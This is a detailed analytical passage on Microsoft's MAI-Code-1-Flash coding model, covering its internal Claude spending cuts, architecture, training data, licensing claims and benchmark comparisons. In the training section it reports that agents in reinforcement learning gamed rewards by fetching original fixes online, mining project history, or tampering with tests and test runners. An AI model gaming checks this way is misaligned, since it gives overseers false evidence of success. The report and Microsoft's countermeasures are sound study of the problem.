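In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* gave the largest figure for Microsoft's spending on Anthropic. Microsoft executives had projected earlier in the year that internal use of Anthropic's technology would cost at least $1 billion a year. Kanchwala wrote that Microsoft had since cut the projection by a third. IT之家's *消息称Meta和微软要求员工减少使用Claude，多用自家AI节省成本* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, put the cut at more than a third.

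It is impossible to tell how much of that reduction came from cancelling Claude Code, because the projection also included Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, and the Claude models inside Copilot. The token budgets and the cheaper default would also have lowered it. Even after the cut, Microsoft expected to spend about $650 million a year on Anthropic's technology for its own staff, so many of its engineers were evidently still using Claude after changing tools.

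Individual limits fell more sharply. BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI* reported that Microsoft's cloud and AI group had cut the monthly AI spending limit per employee from $100,000 to about $10,000. The new limit is still about five times the $2,000 that websites had given as the reason for cancelling Claude Code.

Some engineers probably kept Claude Code, because Warren and Murphy-Hill et al. both wrote that Microsoft was withdrawing "most" licences or withdrawing them from "most" engineers, without identifying the exceptions. In October a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company was directing staff to GitHub Copilot but that engineers remained free to choose other models. Copilot itself offers a choice of models, so this does not mean that anyone could go back to Claude Code. Neither Kanchwala nor IT之家 mentions Microsoft restoring any cancelled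 licences.

The restrictions applied only to Microsoft's staff. IT之家 noted that the company kept selling Claude models to its cloud customers, whose access was covered by a separate agreement with Anthropic. Microsoft's December tutorial, which came five months after most of its engineers had to stop using Claude Code, gives those customers step-by-step instructions for setting it up.

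## How MAI-Code-1-Flash was trained, and on what data

Microsoft already owned Copilot's harness, and with MAI-Code-1-Flash it also had its own coding model to run there. The company described the training in a short model card, a summary of the training data and a long technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a larger model with the same base.

### A large model that computes like a small one

Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) gives the model's size as 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only about 5 billion of them (3.6%), called the active parameters, to process a given token.

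An ordinary, or dense, language model puts every token through all of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers instead contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer combines their outputs. In the base of MAI-Thinking-1, each of these layers has 512 experts and uses eight per token, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). In a line of code, for example, one set of eight might process a variable name and a different set the bracket after it.

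Eight of 512 experts is 1.6%, but other parts of MAI-Thinking-1 run for every token, including the attention layers, which relate a token to the text before it, and a dense layer between each pair of expert layers. The model therefore uses 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters at a time, almost exactly the same share as the coding model. Microsoft hasn't said how many experts the coding model has.

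The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns each expert a subject. The router and the experts develop together during training, and the resulting division of work rarely matches one a person would choose.

The design saves computation but not memory. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, so MAI-Code-1-Flash needs about 10 billion, whereas a dense model of 137 billion parameters would need 274 billion. But the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all 137 billion parameters must stay in memory. At one byte each, they occupy 137 gigabytes, compared with 5 gigabytes for a dense model with the same amount of computation. This trade-off suits Microsoft, which can serve many Copilot users at once from a single copy in a data centre, but it would not suit someone running the model on a laptop.

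The model's two parameter counts, total and active, caused some confusion at launch. On 2 June Suleyman wrote that the model had "5 billion parameters", and by 4 June he had corrected this to "5 billion active parameters". Willison (2026), who was at Build, made the same mistake about both of Microsoft's new text models. He was impressed that MAI-Thinking-1 could do so well with 35 billion parameters, because he often ran larger models on his laptop. He later added a correction.

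### The base that both models share

Microsoft AI first trained a general base model, MAI-Base-1, to predict the next token in 30 trillion tokens of text. Training ran on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. Lockwood, in *MAI-1*, puts the training time at 459 hours, or about 19 days, which comes to 3.76 million chip-hours.

The base model was already suited to coding because code made up 54.6% of its training text, compared with 15.8% for science and engineering and 14.9% for general web pages. The rest was mathematics, books and journals, other PDF documents and text in languages other than English. Microsoft AI chose these proportions by training thousands of small models on different mixtures and measuring how well each predicted text it hadn't seen. Coding counted for half of the overall score.

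One experiment suggests that training on so much code may not have hurt the model much in other subjects. Microsoft AI trained two models from an earlier generation, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens each. Code made up around half of one mixture, and the other had much more science and mathematics. The second model was better at predicting scientific text at first, as expected from the small-scale tests, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training. Microsoft AI attributes this to the science mixture's reliance on two repetitive sources, which helped small models more than large ones. The result may therefore reflect repetition more than any benefit of code for science.

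The model then went through mid-training on a further 3.55 trillion tokens of the best material from the same sources. Code stayed at 55% of the data, and science and mathematics rose to 35%. Mid-training also extended the context window from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000, which allows much longer agent sessions.

From this point, Microsoft AI trained the two models differently. It used reinforcement learning to give MAI-Thinking-1 its reasoning ability. In this method, a model practises on tasks and is adjusted according to an automatic score. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and competitive programming, one for agent work and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, with the rest tied. They preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1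 by 52% to 43%.

MAI-Code-1-Flash branched off before any of this, from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the base model) taken after mid-training. It therefore inherited the base model's knowledge of code and prose but had to learn reasoning and agent work separately.

### From the base to a coding agent

The June model card does not explain how Microsoft went from 35 billion active parameters to 5 billion. More training cannot reduce that number, so Microsoft must have shrunk the checkpoint first. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), published with the August update, confirms this. It describes the training in almost the same words, but gives the starting point as a "compressed 5B-active-parameter mid-training checkpoint".

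Neither card explains the compression. Engineers usually compress a model by removing layers, experts or parts of them, and then training what is left to imitate the original. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) lists a dataset named "Mid-training RKLD synthetic data", which may be a clue. RKLD probably stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's. For each possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the compressed model's probability divided by the original's, and then averages these values, weighted by the compressed model's probabilities. The result is high when the compressed model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the original. Training to reduce it would make the compressed model keep to answers that the original would also give.

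The next step was light supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good responses. These examples taught the model to follow instructions and to write its requests in the format a harness needs to carry them out.

In the next phase, which Microsoft calls "mid2", it trained the model on about 2 million synthetic agent tasks, which were created by AI models. The training had two stages, with the simpler tasks first. According to the data summary, the tasks included questions about single files and whole projects, tasks based on past code changes, and work on user interfaces. Microsoft used synthetic tasks because people couldn't write enough of them, and because a program can check the answers to many coding tasks.

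Mid2 probably also made the last step, reinforcement learning, possible. A model that fails every attempt at a task gets the same score each time, so it learns nothing from that task. A model already trained on two million easier tasks will solve at least some of the hard ones. MAI-Thinking-1 had no such preparation and began reinforcement learning without having been trained on any examples of step-by-step reasoning.

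The last step was reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments, each a simulated task with an automatic score. Microsoft says it used other models to rewrite task descriptions, write scoring criteria and judge intermediate steps, so that the tasks stayed useful as MAI-Code-1-Flash improved.

### What an environment contains and how the model learns from it

The technical report describes how Microsoft AI built coding environments for MAI-Thinking-1. The environments for the smaller MAI-Code-1-Flash were probably similar, and some may have been the same.

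Microsoft AI began with 102 million public pull requests on GitHub. It kept about 4.87 million that had been accepted, changed fewer than 15 files, included both code and tests, and were linked to a bug report or request. An AI agent then tried to get the project for each one running in an isolated container, and succeeded for 2.08 million. Microsoft AI next checked that the tests could distinguish a broken program from a repaired one, which left 745,452. In the final checks, it kept only tasks whose scoring program rejected an empty answer and accepted the original programmer's fix every time. This left 265,617 tasks from 94,044 projects.

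The export bug described earlier would make a suitable task. The model would get the bug report and the project as it was before the fix. The scoring program would hold back a test that checks for the last order. To earn the reward, the model would have to make that test pass without breaking any test that passed before.

Agents can also cheat to get the reward, and Microsoft AI found three common ways they did this. Some looked up the original fix on the internet, so Microsoft AI cut off or restricted their access. Some found the fix in the project's saved history, so Microsoft AI deleted the history after the date of the bug. Others changed the tests or the software that runs them. Microsoft AI restored the test files before scoring and had another model watch for tampering, but acknowledged that it could not easily block every such trick.

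The learning algorithm is a version of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. Microsoft AI had the model try each task 128 times. The advantage of an attempt, which determines how strongly the model learns from it, is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts fix the export bug and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. A success on a hard task counts for more than one on an easy task. If 96 attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only about +0.6.

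The method is crude because a successful attempt may include pointless steps, and training reinforces these along with the useful ones. It still works because pointless steps also appear in failed attempts, so their effects roughly cancel out over many attempts.

Microsoft AI saved computing time by ending work on a task after 16 attempts if none or more than 12 had succeeded. It also discarded any task with a final success rate below 10% or above 80%, because the model learns little from a group of attempts with nearly identical results. Two further changes kept training stable over thousands of steps. One automatically adjusted how quickly unlikely tokens could become more likely, to keep the model from settling on a single approach too soon or becoming too random. The other limited the effect of any token whose probability had changed greatly since the attempt.

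Microsoft doesn't name the training algorithm in MAI-Code-1-Flash's model card. The same lab trained both models within a few months of each other, so their methods are probably not very different.

### Practising inside Copilot

MAI-Thinking-1 learned software engineering with two tools, one that runs commands and one that replaces text in a file. MAI-Code-1-Flash learned with Copilot's production harness, the software that serves Copilot users, so it practiced on Copilot's tools with the same names, instructions and formats as in real use. In the export bug example, it would have learned how Copilot searches a project, how much of a long test result comes back and what format Copilot requires for an edit.

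During training, Microsoft AI also tested successive versions of the model on tasks adapted from records of real Copilot use. Improvements in these tests were likely to carry over to the product. Anthropic and OpenAI can also test their models in Copilot, but they have to train models that work in many companies' tools, including their own.

The model may have learned habits that work only with Copilot's tools. It could then make more mistakes in another code editor, or in Copilot itself after GitHub redesigns a tool. All the coding results Microsoft published for the model at launch came from Copilot's harness, so they can't show how large this effect is.

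MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% on a benchmark of work in the terminal, compared with 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft AI pointed out that it had not trained MAI-Thinking-1 in that kind of environment. The much smaller MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 54.8% on the same benchmark in Copilot's harness. The test set-ups differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training a model in the kind of environment where it is tested can make up for having far fewer parameters.

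Microsoft had little reason to worry about this in June, because the model was available only in Copilot in Visual Studio Code, with Copilot CLI to follow. A specialised model suits that plan well, but it is less suited to Suleyman's promise that developers could get the MAI models through outside services such as OpenRouter and connect them to any harness they liked.

### Adaptive solution length

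Microsoft trained the model to give short answers to simple requests and to reason longer about hard ones. Microsoft calls this "adaptive solution length control".

The coding model's card doesn't include a formula, but the report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives one that would have this effect. Leaving out a small bonus for reasoning in English, the reward for an attempt is

reward = task reward − 0.25 × success rate × (tokens used ÷ maximum tokens)

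The success rate is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeed, so it measures how easy the task is for the model at that moment. For an attempt that uses 16,000 tokens out of a maximum of 64,000, the penalty on an easy task with a success rate of 80% is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.05. On a hard task with a success rate of 10%, it is about 0.006, one-eighth as much.

The penalty is always small compared with the reward of 1 for solving the task, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. It matters mainly when GRPO compares two successful attempts, because both earn the same task reward and the shorter one therefore scores higher. Over time the model drops repeated checks and detours on easy tasks but keeps them on hard ones, where they may lead to a solution. Microsoft AI removed the penalty in the final stage of MAI-Thinking-1's reasoning training, when the maximum rose to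 128,000 tokens.

Judging by Microsoft's figures, the coding model seems to adjust its token use to the difficulty of the task. It used an average of 10,800 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, and 28,000 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 used nearly as many tokens on the easier set (27,300) as on the harder one (29,800). The launch post advertised "harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens", but that saving comes from the easier benchmark, and the saving on SWE-Bench Pro was only 6%.

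### The claim of "zero distillation"

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a quick way to build a capable model because the new model can copy solutions that the older one took a long time to learn. Microsoft AI argued against it, saying that an imitator is "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher". Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* also suggests a commercial reason to avoid it. Businesses worry about copyright, and they can trace a model's origins more easily if no other company's model was used to train it.

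Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash partly on the output of its own models. Microsoft AI's technical report describes distilling the three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1, and restarting its training several times with examples that earlier versions had produced. The data summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash lists nine training datasets that came from Microsoft's internal models. Taken literally, then, Suleyman was wrong to say at Build that MAI-Thinking-1 had "absolutely zero distillation", and to extend the claim to all seven models in his launch post.

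Suleyman presumably meant distillation from other companies' models, and on 8 June Microsoft changed the sentence about all seven models to make that clear. This narrower claim is much more plausible. The technical report says that Microsoft AI used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. Some will have got through, since no filter catches them all, but training on a few such pages is very different from deliberately copying another company's model.

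The data summary leaves one doubt about the narrower claim. In it, Microsoft names OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 as examples of models on the market that generated synthetic data. Microsoft used such models to label and sort data, find duplicates and describe public code in plain English. If those descriptions became part of the training text, MAI-Code-1-Flash learned at least something directly from OpenAI's models.

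Two months later Microsoft answered the same question differently. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) states that the company did not use publicly available models "to create synthetic outputs for direct training", and that the synthetic text came from versions of its own base model. Both answers can be true if Microsoft used the OpenAI models' descriptions only to choose and organise code. This is more likely because the August model builds on the June one, but Microsoft gave no reason for the change. Even if Microsoft did train the June model on the descriptions, they would have passed on very little of GPT-5's problem-solving skill, because they described existing code.

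Suleyman also exaggerated when he wrote that Microsoft had built "every component of the system" itself. MAI-Thinking-1 uses OpenAI's method of dividing text into tokens, which Microsoft AI chose because its tools already worked with it. The model's reinforcement learning relied on SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba helped find near-duplicates in the training data.

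### "Clean and appropriately licensed"

Microsoft's claims about licensing drew more criticism. In the keynote, Suleyman promised a "commercially licensed data lineage" for MAI-Thinking-1, so that companies could use the model "with complete confidence". The original version of Microsoft's launch post, *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), described the coding model's data as "clean and appropriately licensed". Stored copies of the posts show that the wording had changed by 8 June.

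| Post | Early wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI on MAI-Code-1-Flash | "clean and appropriately licensed data" | "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data, without distillation from third-party models" |
| Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* | "clean and appropriately licensed data" | "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data" |
| Suleyman on all seven models | "hill-climbing from the bottom with zero distillation" | "We don't distill from other labs and we don't rely on opaque data" |
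| Suleyman on the lab, further down | "Our datasets are clean and appropriately licensed" | no change |

The new wording means something different. Data is traceable if Microsoft knows where it came from, whether or not the owner gave permission. "Enterprise-grade" has no fixed meaning for training data. Only Microsoft can trace the data, because it left the full list of datasets and suppliers out of its technical report for legal, competitive and other reasons.

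Microsoft's data summary, dated launch day, had already shown why the first wording was a problem. It lists public GitHub projects, Wikipedia, books, and Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages. Other sources include pages that Microsoft's search crawler, Bingbot, collected between February 2024 and December 2025, and material that Microsoft had licensed or otherwise acquired from other companies. Microsoft ticked "yes" on the form when asked whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent.

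On launch day, Willison hoped that these might be the first really useful coding models trained without "an unlicensed dump of the web". After reading the technical report, he withdrew this and wrote that the data had "the same licensing problems as all of the other major LLMs". He quoted figures showing that Microsoft's own crawler had collected about 1.2 trillion pages, of which 794 billion remained after a first round of filtering, and that Common Crawl had supplied 24.2 billion after all filtering.

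The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* took up his point and assumed that Microsoft was relying on fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts are still deciding how far that rule covers AI training. Microsoft's crawler skips pages whose owners have opted out, but the article objected that this puts the burden on the owners and compared it to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in. It concluded that Microsoft did what every other AI company does and then marketed the result as unusually clean. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*, written for people who work in legal compliance, was milder and called the technical paper "more nuanced" than the sales pitch.

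Code was a much larger part of the training data than the web pages critics concentrated on. Some licences for public GitHub code let anyone reuse it for any purpose, while others require credit or impose conditions on new programs that include it. Code without a licence remains entirely its author's. This code is probably a bigger concern than Common Crawl for anyone asking whether a coding model could reproduce protected work.

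On a more generous reading, "appropriately licensed" in the original claim might mean that Microsoft bought a licence wherever it believed the law required one. European law, for example, lets companies copy public web pages for data mining unless the owner has objected, and Microsoft says it respects such objections. It also left out paywalled pages and sites on a US government list of piracy markets. This reading is hard to apply to "commercially licensed", the phrase Suleyman used on stage, and most customers would have taken either phrase to mean that the owners had agreed.

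Microsoft also used prompts from Copilot users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out, starting when GitHub's new data policy took effect. It removed identifying details, images and records of tool use. The prompts served as practice questions in reinforcement learning, and MAI-Code-1-Flash wrote its own answers to them. They also helped train an internal model that scores answers. The summary doesn't list prompts from business customers, the group to whom Microsoft was promoting its clean data.

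Neither Willison nor The Decoder reported a reply from Microsoft. The closest thing to a reply is the revision of 8 June, six days after the launch. The revised posts give the date of the update but not the reason, so the criticism may or may not have been the cause. If Microsoft meant to withdraw the claim about licensing, it missed a passage further down in the revised post, where Suleyman still wrote that the company did not rely on "unlicensed or opaque data".

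## How MAI-Code-1-Flash did on coding tests

On launch day, Microsoft published test results comparing MAI-Code-1-Flash with only one rival, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. MAI-Code-1-Flash had the higher pass rate on all four coding benchmarks and used fewer tokens on each. In August, Microsoft published new figures for two of the four, and the lead was much smaller on both.

### What the four benchmarks ask of a model

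SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. As in Microsoft AI's training tasks, it has to make the tests for the bug pass without breaking any that passed before, and a single failed test means no credit.

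OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions. The range of projects is narrow. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) reports that 850 of the older benchmark's 2,294 problems come from Django, a framework for building websites. SWE-Bench Multilingual applies the same method to 300 problems in nine languages other than Python, including Java, Go and Rust.

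SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* puts the average reference solution at 107 lines of code across four files. The model gets a description of the problem and a list of requirements, and the grading works as in SWE-Bench Verified. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale took them from projects whose licences impose strict conditions on reuse, hoping AI companies would leave such code out of their training data. Scale keeps another 1,134 tasks private, so Microsoft presumably used the public ones.

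Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, ranging from system administration to training other models, which the model does in the terminal of an isolated computer. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach 62% accuracy on reviews the model wasn't given. Here too, the model gets no credit for a task if it fails any test. The tests check only the final state of the computer, as Snorkel AI notes, so the model can use any sequence of commands.

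### The June results

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash, pass rate | Claude Haiku 4.5, pass rate | MAI-Code-1-Flash, tokens per task | Claude Haiku 4.5, tokens per task | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 10,800 | 27,300 | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 28,000 | 29,800 | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 15,300 | 17,200 | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 21,600 | 25,000 | 14% |

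Microsoft ran both models in Copilot's production harness with the same settings. However, only MAI-Code-1-Flash had been trained in that harness, which may have given it an advantage.

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error is about 4 points either way on SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 5 on SWE-Bench Multilingual and 10 on Terminal-Bench 2. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the difference between their scores is somewhat more certain than these margins suggest. The lead on SWE-Bench Multilingual is still only about eight problems and could easily be luck. The lead on SWE-Bench Pro is too large to be luck, at about 117 tasks if Microsoft used the public set.

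### "Up to 60% fewer tokens"

The 60% saving in Microsoft AI's launch post is for SWE-Bench Verified. On the other three benchmarks, the saving was between 6% and 14%. The post names SWE-Bench Verified alongside the 60% figure in one passage but not in another, so a reader of the second passage might expect a typical saving of perhaps half.

The low savings figures may understate MAI-Code-1-Flash's efficiency, because Haiku used many of its tokens on failed attempts. If the averages cover every attempt, dividing them by the pass rate gives the tokens used per solved task. On SWE-Bench Pro that is about 55,000 for MAI-Code-1-Flash and 85,000 for Haiku, a saving of 35%. Microsoft describes the averages as tokens "per completed task", which could also mean solved tasks only. In that case the calculation doesn't apply, but MAI-Code-1-Flash's average probably includes harder problems that Haiku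 never solved, so the 6% saving would still be too low for a comparison on equal tasks.

The figures almost certainly count only the text the models write, because including the text that a harness resends at every step would make them far higher. Customers generally pay for the text a model reads as well, so writing 60% less would not cut the bill by 60%.

### How the figures for Haiku moved

In Microsoft's August model card, Haiku's pass rate on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 66.6% to 69.8%, and its average token use fell from 27,300 to 20,900. The figures for MAI-Code-1-Flash were the same as in June. Compared with Haiku's new results, MAI-Code-1-Flash uses 48% fewer tokens, instead of 60% fewer, and its pass rate is 1.8 points higher, a difference of nine problems out of 500.

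Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so Microsoft most likely tested it differently. Luck could explain 16 more solved problems, but is unlikely to explain a 23% drop in the average length of 500 attempts. GitHub may have improved the harness over the summer. If so, Microsoft seems to have rerun Haiku in the new version but reused the June result for its own model, whose two figures are unchanged. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference in the August card, and repeats that all the models ran in the same harness.

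Terminal-Bench changed even more. On 6 May, four weeks before the launch, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that later changed, some gave the agent too little computing power, and others had instructions that didn't match the tests. For example, the instructions for one task specified a query in the PostgreSQL database language, but its tests were written for a different language. Microsoft used the old version in June and switched to the new one for the August card.

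Haiku's score rose to 49.4% on the repaired version, as most models' scores did. MAI-Code-1-Flash fell to 51.7%, which cut its lead from 13.2 points to 2.3, or two tasks. Its token use dropped by a third to 14,200 while Haiku's barely changed, so it now used 44% fewer tokens than Haiku, up from 14%. The model may have been running with different settings by then, stopping sooner on some tasks. The first card's results suggest that it is much better than Haiku at terminal tasks and uses slightly fewer tokens, while the second card's suggest that it is about as good and uses far fewer.

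### Haiku in other harnesses

Other testers got different scores for Haiku, some higher than Microsoft's and some lower. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* reports the highest, 73.3% on SWE-Bench Verified. According to TechBriefly (2025), Anthropic averaged 50 trials in a simple harness with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, and allowed the model up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning. On Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* reports 44% on a small sample of the same benchmark, using a general-purpose harness.

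| Benchmark | Tester | Claude Haiku 4.5, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Anthropic | 73.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Microsoft, August | 69.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Microsoft, June | 66.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale Labs | 39.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Microsoft, June | 35.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Microsoft, June | 41.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Vals AI | 38.2% |

Haiku would be ahead of MAI-Code-1-Flash on SWE-Bench Verified if Anthropic's figure were used. That doesn't make Microsoft's figure wrong, because Anthropic chose a set-up that suited Haiku and let it reason for a long time. Few Copilot users would want to pay for that much reasoning on a routine fix. Microsoft's test is narrower, but it is more useful to Copilot users because it measures how well each model works inside Copilot.

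Copilot's harness did not always hold Haiku back either, since Haiku scored higher with it on Terminal-Bench 2 than in Vals AI's test. On SWE-Bench Pro, Scale's figure for Haiku is 39.5%, plus or minus 3.6 points, and Microsoft's 35.2% is just below that range. Using Scale's figure would still leave MAI-Code-1-Flash almost 12 points ahead. Of the four leads, this one depends least on whose figure for Haiku is used.

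### Was Haiku the right rival?

Claude Haiku 4.5 was more than seven months old when Microsoft compared MAI-Code-1-Flash with it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* described it as a small model that could match the larger Claude Sonnet 4 at coding for a third of the cost. That was a strong claim in October 2025, but small models improved quickly over the winter.

Haiku was a practical choice because Copilot's Auto setting could already pick it, and Microsoft had to know whether its own model could take over that work. Tech Times called the comparison fair for models of this class, but warned that the scores came from Microsoft and that beating Haiku is not the same as beating the best models.

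GitHub made a broader claim, that the model had "outperform[ed] other small models in early testing", but didn't name those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March, was an obvious candidate. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists it at 54.4% on SWE-Bench Pro and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano at 52.4%. Both scores are slightly higher than MAI-Code-1-Flash's, though they come from other harnesses. For its August card, Microsoft ran GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1-Flash in Copilot's harness. GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, nine points more than MAI-Code-1-Flash. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini scored 2.4 points lower but used 13% fewer tokens. GitHub's claim therefore holds against Haiku but is doubtful against GPT-5.4 mini.

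A harder comparison is with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released in April for anyone to download. It has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. It therefore needs about a quarter of the memory of MAI-Code-1-Flash and three-fifths of the computation per token. Alibaba Cloud reported the following scores:

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
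|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 54.8% | 51.5% |

Each model leads on two benchmarks, and the largest lead is just over three points. If the scores are comparable, Microsoft spent months training a model that performs about as well as one it could have downloaded for free.

Alibaba's scores for Qwen and Microsoft's scores for MAI-Code-1-Flash are not quite comparable. Alibaba used its own harness for the three SWE-Bench sets, and it corrected some faulty SWE-Bench Pro tasks before testing, which would normally raise a score. On Terminal-Bench, it allowed three hours per task and averaged five runs. Qwen might also do worse with Copilot's tools, which it wasn't trained to use. Microsoft could settle this by running Qwen in Copilot's harness, but neither its June nor its August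 model card includes Qwen.

I would call the results a draw, but Alibaba's table doesn't include token counts, and a model that needs three times as many steps can have the same pass rate and still be a worse choice for Copilot. The objection still weakens the launch claim of "best-in-class quality for its size", because a smaller model scored about the same.

### Reasoning, visual coding and trap questions

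In Microsoft's tests outside ordinary programming, MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 84.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Haiku scored 73.2%. On AMO Bench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 40% and Haiku 16%. MAI-Code-1-Flash also led by 28.9 points on IF Bench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, as an agent must when it writes requests to its harness.

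MAI-Code-1-Flash scored slightly below Haiku, 36.4% to 36.6%, on Artifacts Bench, the only test in the June card of "visual generation coding", meaning code for things people look at, such as web pages. Microsoft AI nevertheless claimed in its post that the model was ahead in this area too. A better claim, and an accurate one, would have been that the model matched Haiku using 12,000 tokens per task instead of 23,600.

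The post also describes a test that Microsoft AI wrote to find out whether models reason or repeat familiar answers. It has 186 questions in 34 categories, including impossible tasks, questions with too little information and altered versions of famous puzzles. One such puzzle is the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors that hide two goats and a car. The host opens another door to show a goat, and the player should switch, which wins the car two times in three. If there are instead two cars and one goat, and the host reveals a car, the player should stay, so a model that has only memorised "switch" gets it wrong.

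MAI-Code-1-Flash reached an "adjusted accuracy" of 85.8%. Microsoft AI reported that this beat Haiku but gave neither Haiku's score nor the method of adjustment. It also acknowledged that the model scored below 50% on Einstellung traps, which are problems that look solvable by a familiar method but need a different one. The test had 186 questions in 34 categories, an average of five or six per category, so that result may rest on very few questions.

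### What the benchmarks are still worth

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores in February 2026, more than three months before Microsoft put the benchmark at the top of its table. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

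The other fault was contamination, meaning that the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

MAI-Code-1-Flash may have the same problem, since its training data included public GitHub projects. Microsoft also lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the datasets it used in the later stages of training. These may well contain different problems in the same format, which would be legitimate, but a model trained on that format will tend to score higher on the benchmark than on unfamiliar work.

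Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its own earlier estimate of the error rate was lower, at 5% to 10%. Faulty tests matter most near the top of the scale, where the best models have few other problems left to solve. At around 70%, a better model can still score higher. A 20-point gap between two models in the same harness would be informative, but a gap of nine problems is not, because dozens of the problems in the set are faulty.

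OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and a group of engineers found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two.

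Faults of that kind lower both models' scores, so they can't easily explain a 16-point lead. If neither model could pass the broken 30% of tasks, their pass rates on the sound tasks would be about 73% and 50%, a wider lead of about 23 points. Other faults raise scores, because some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

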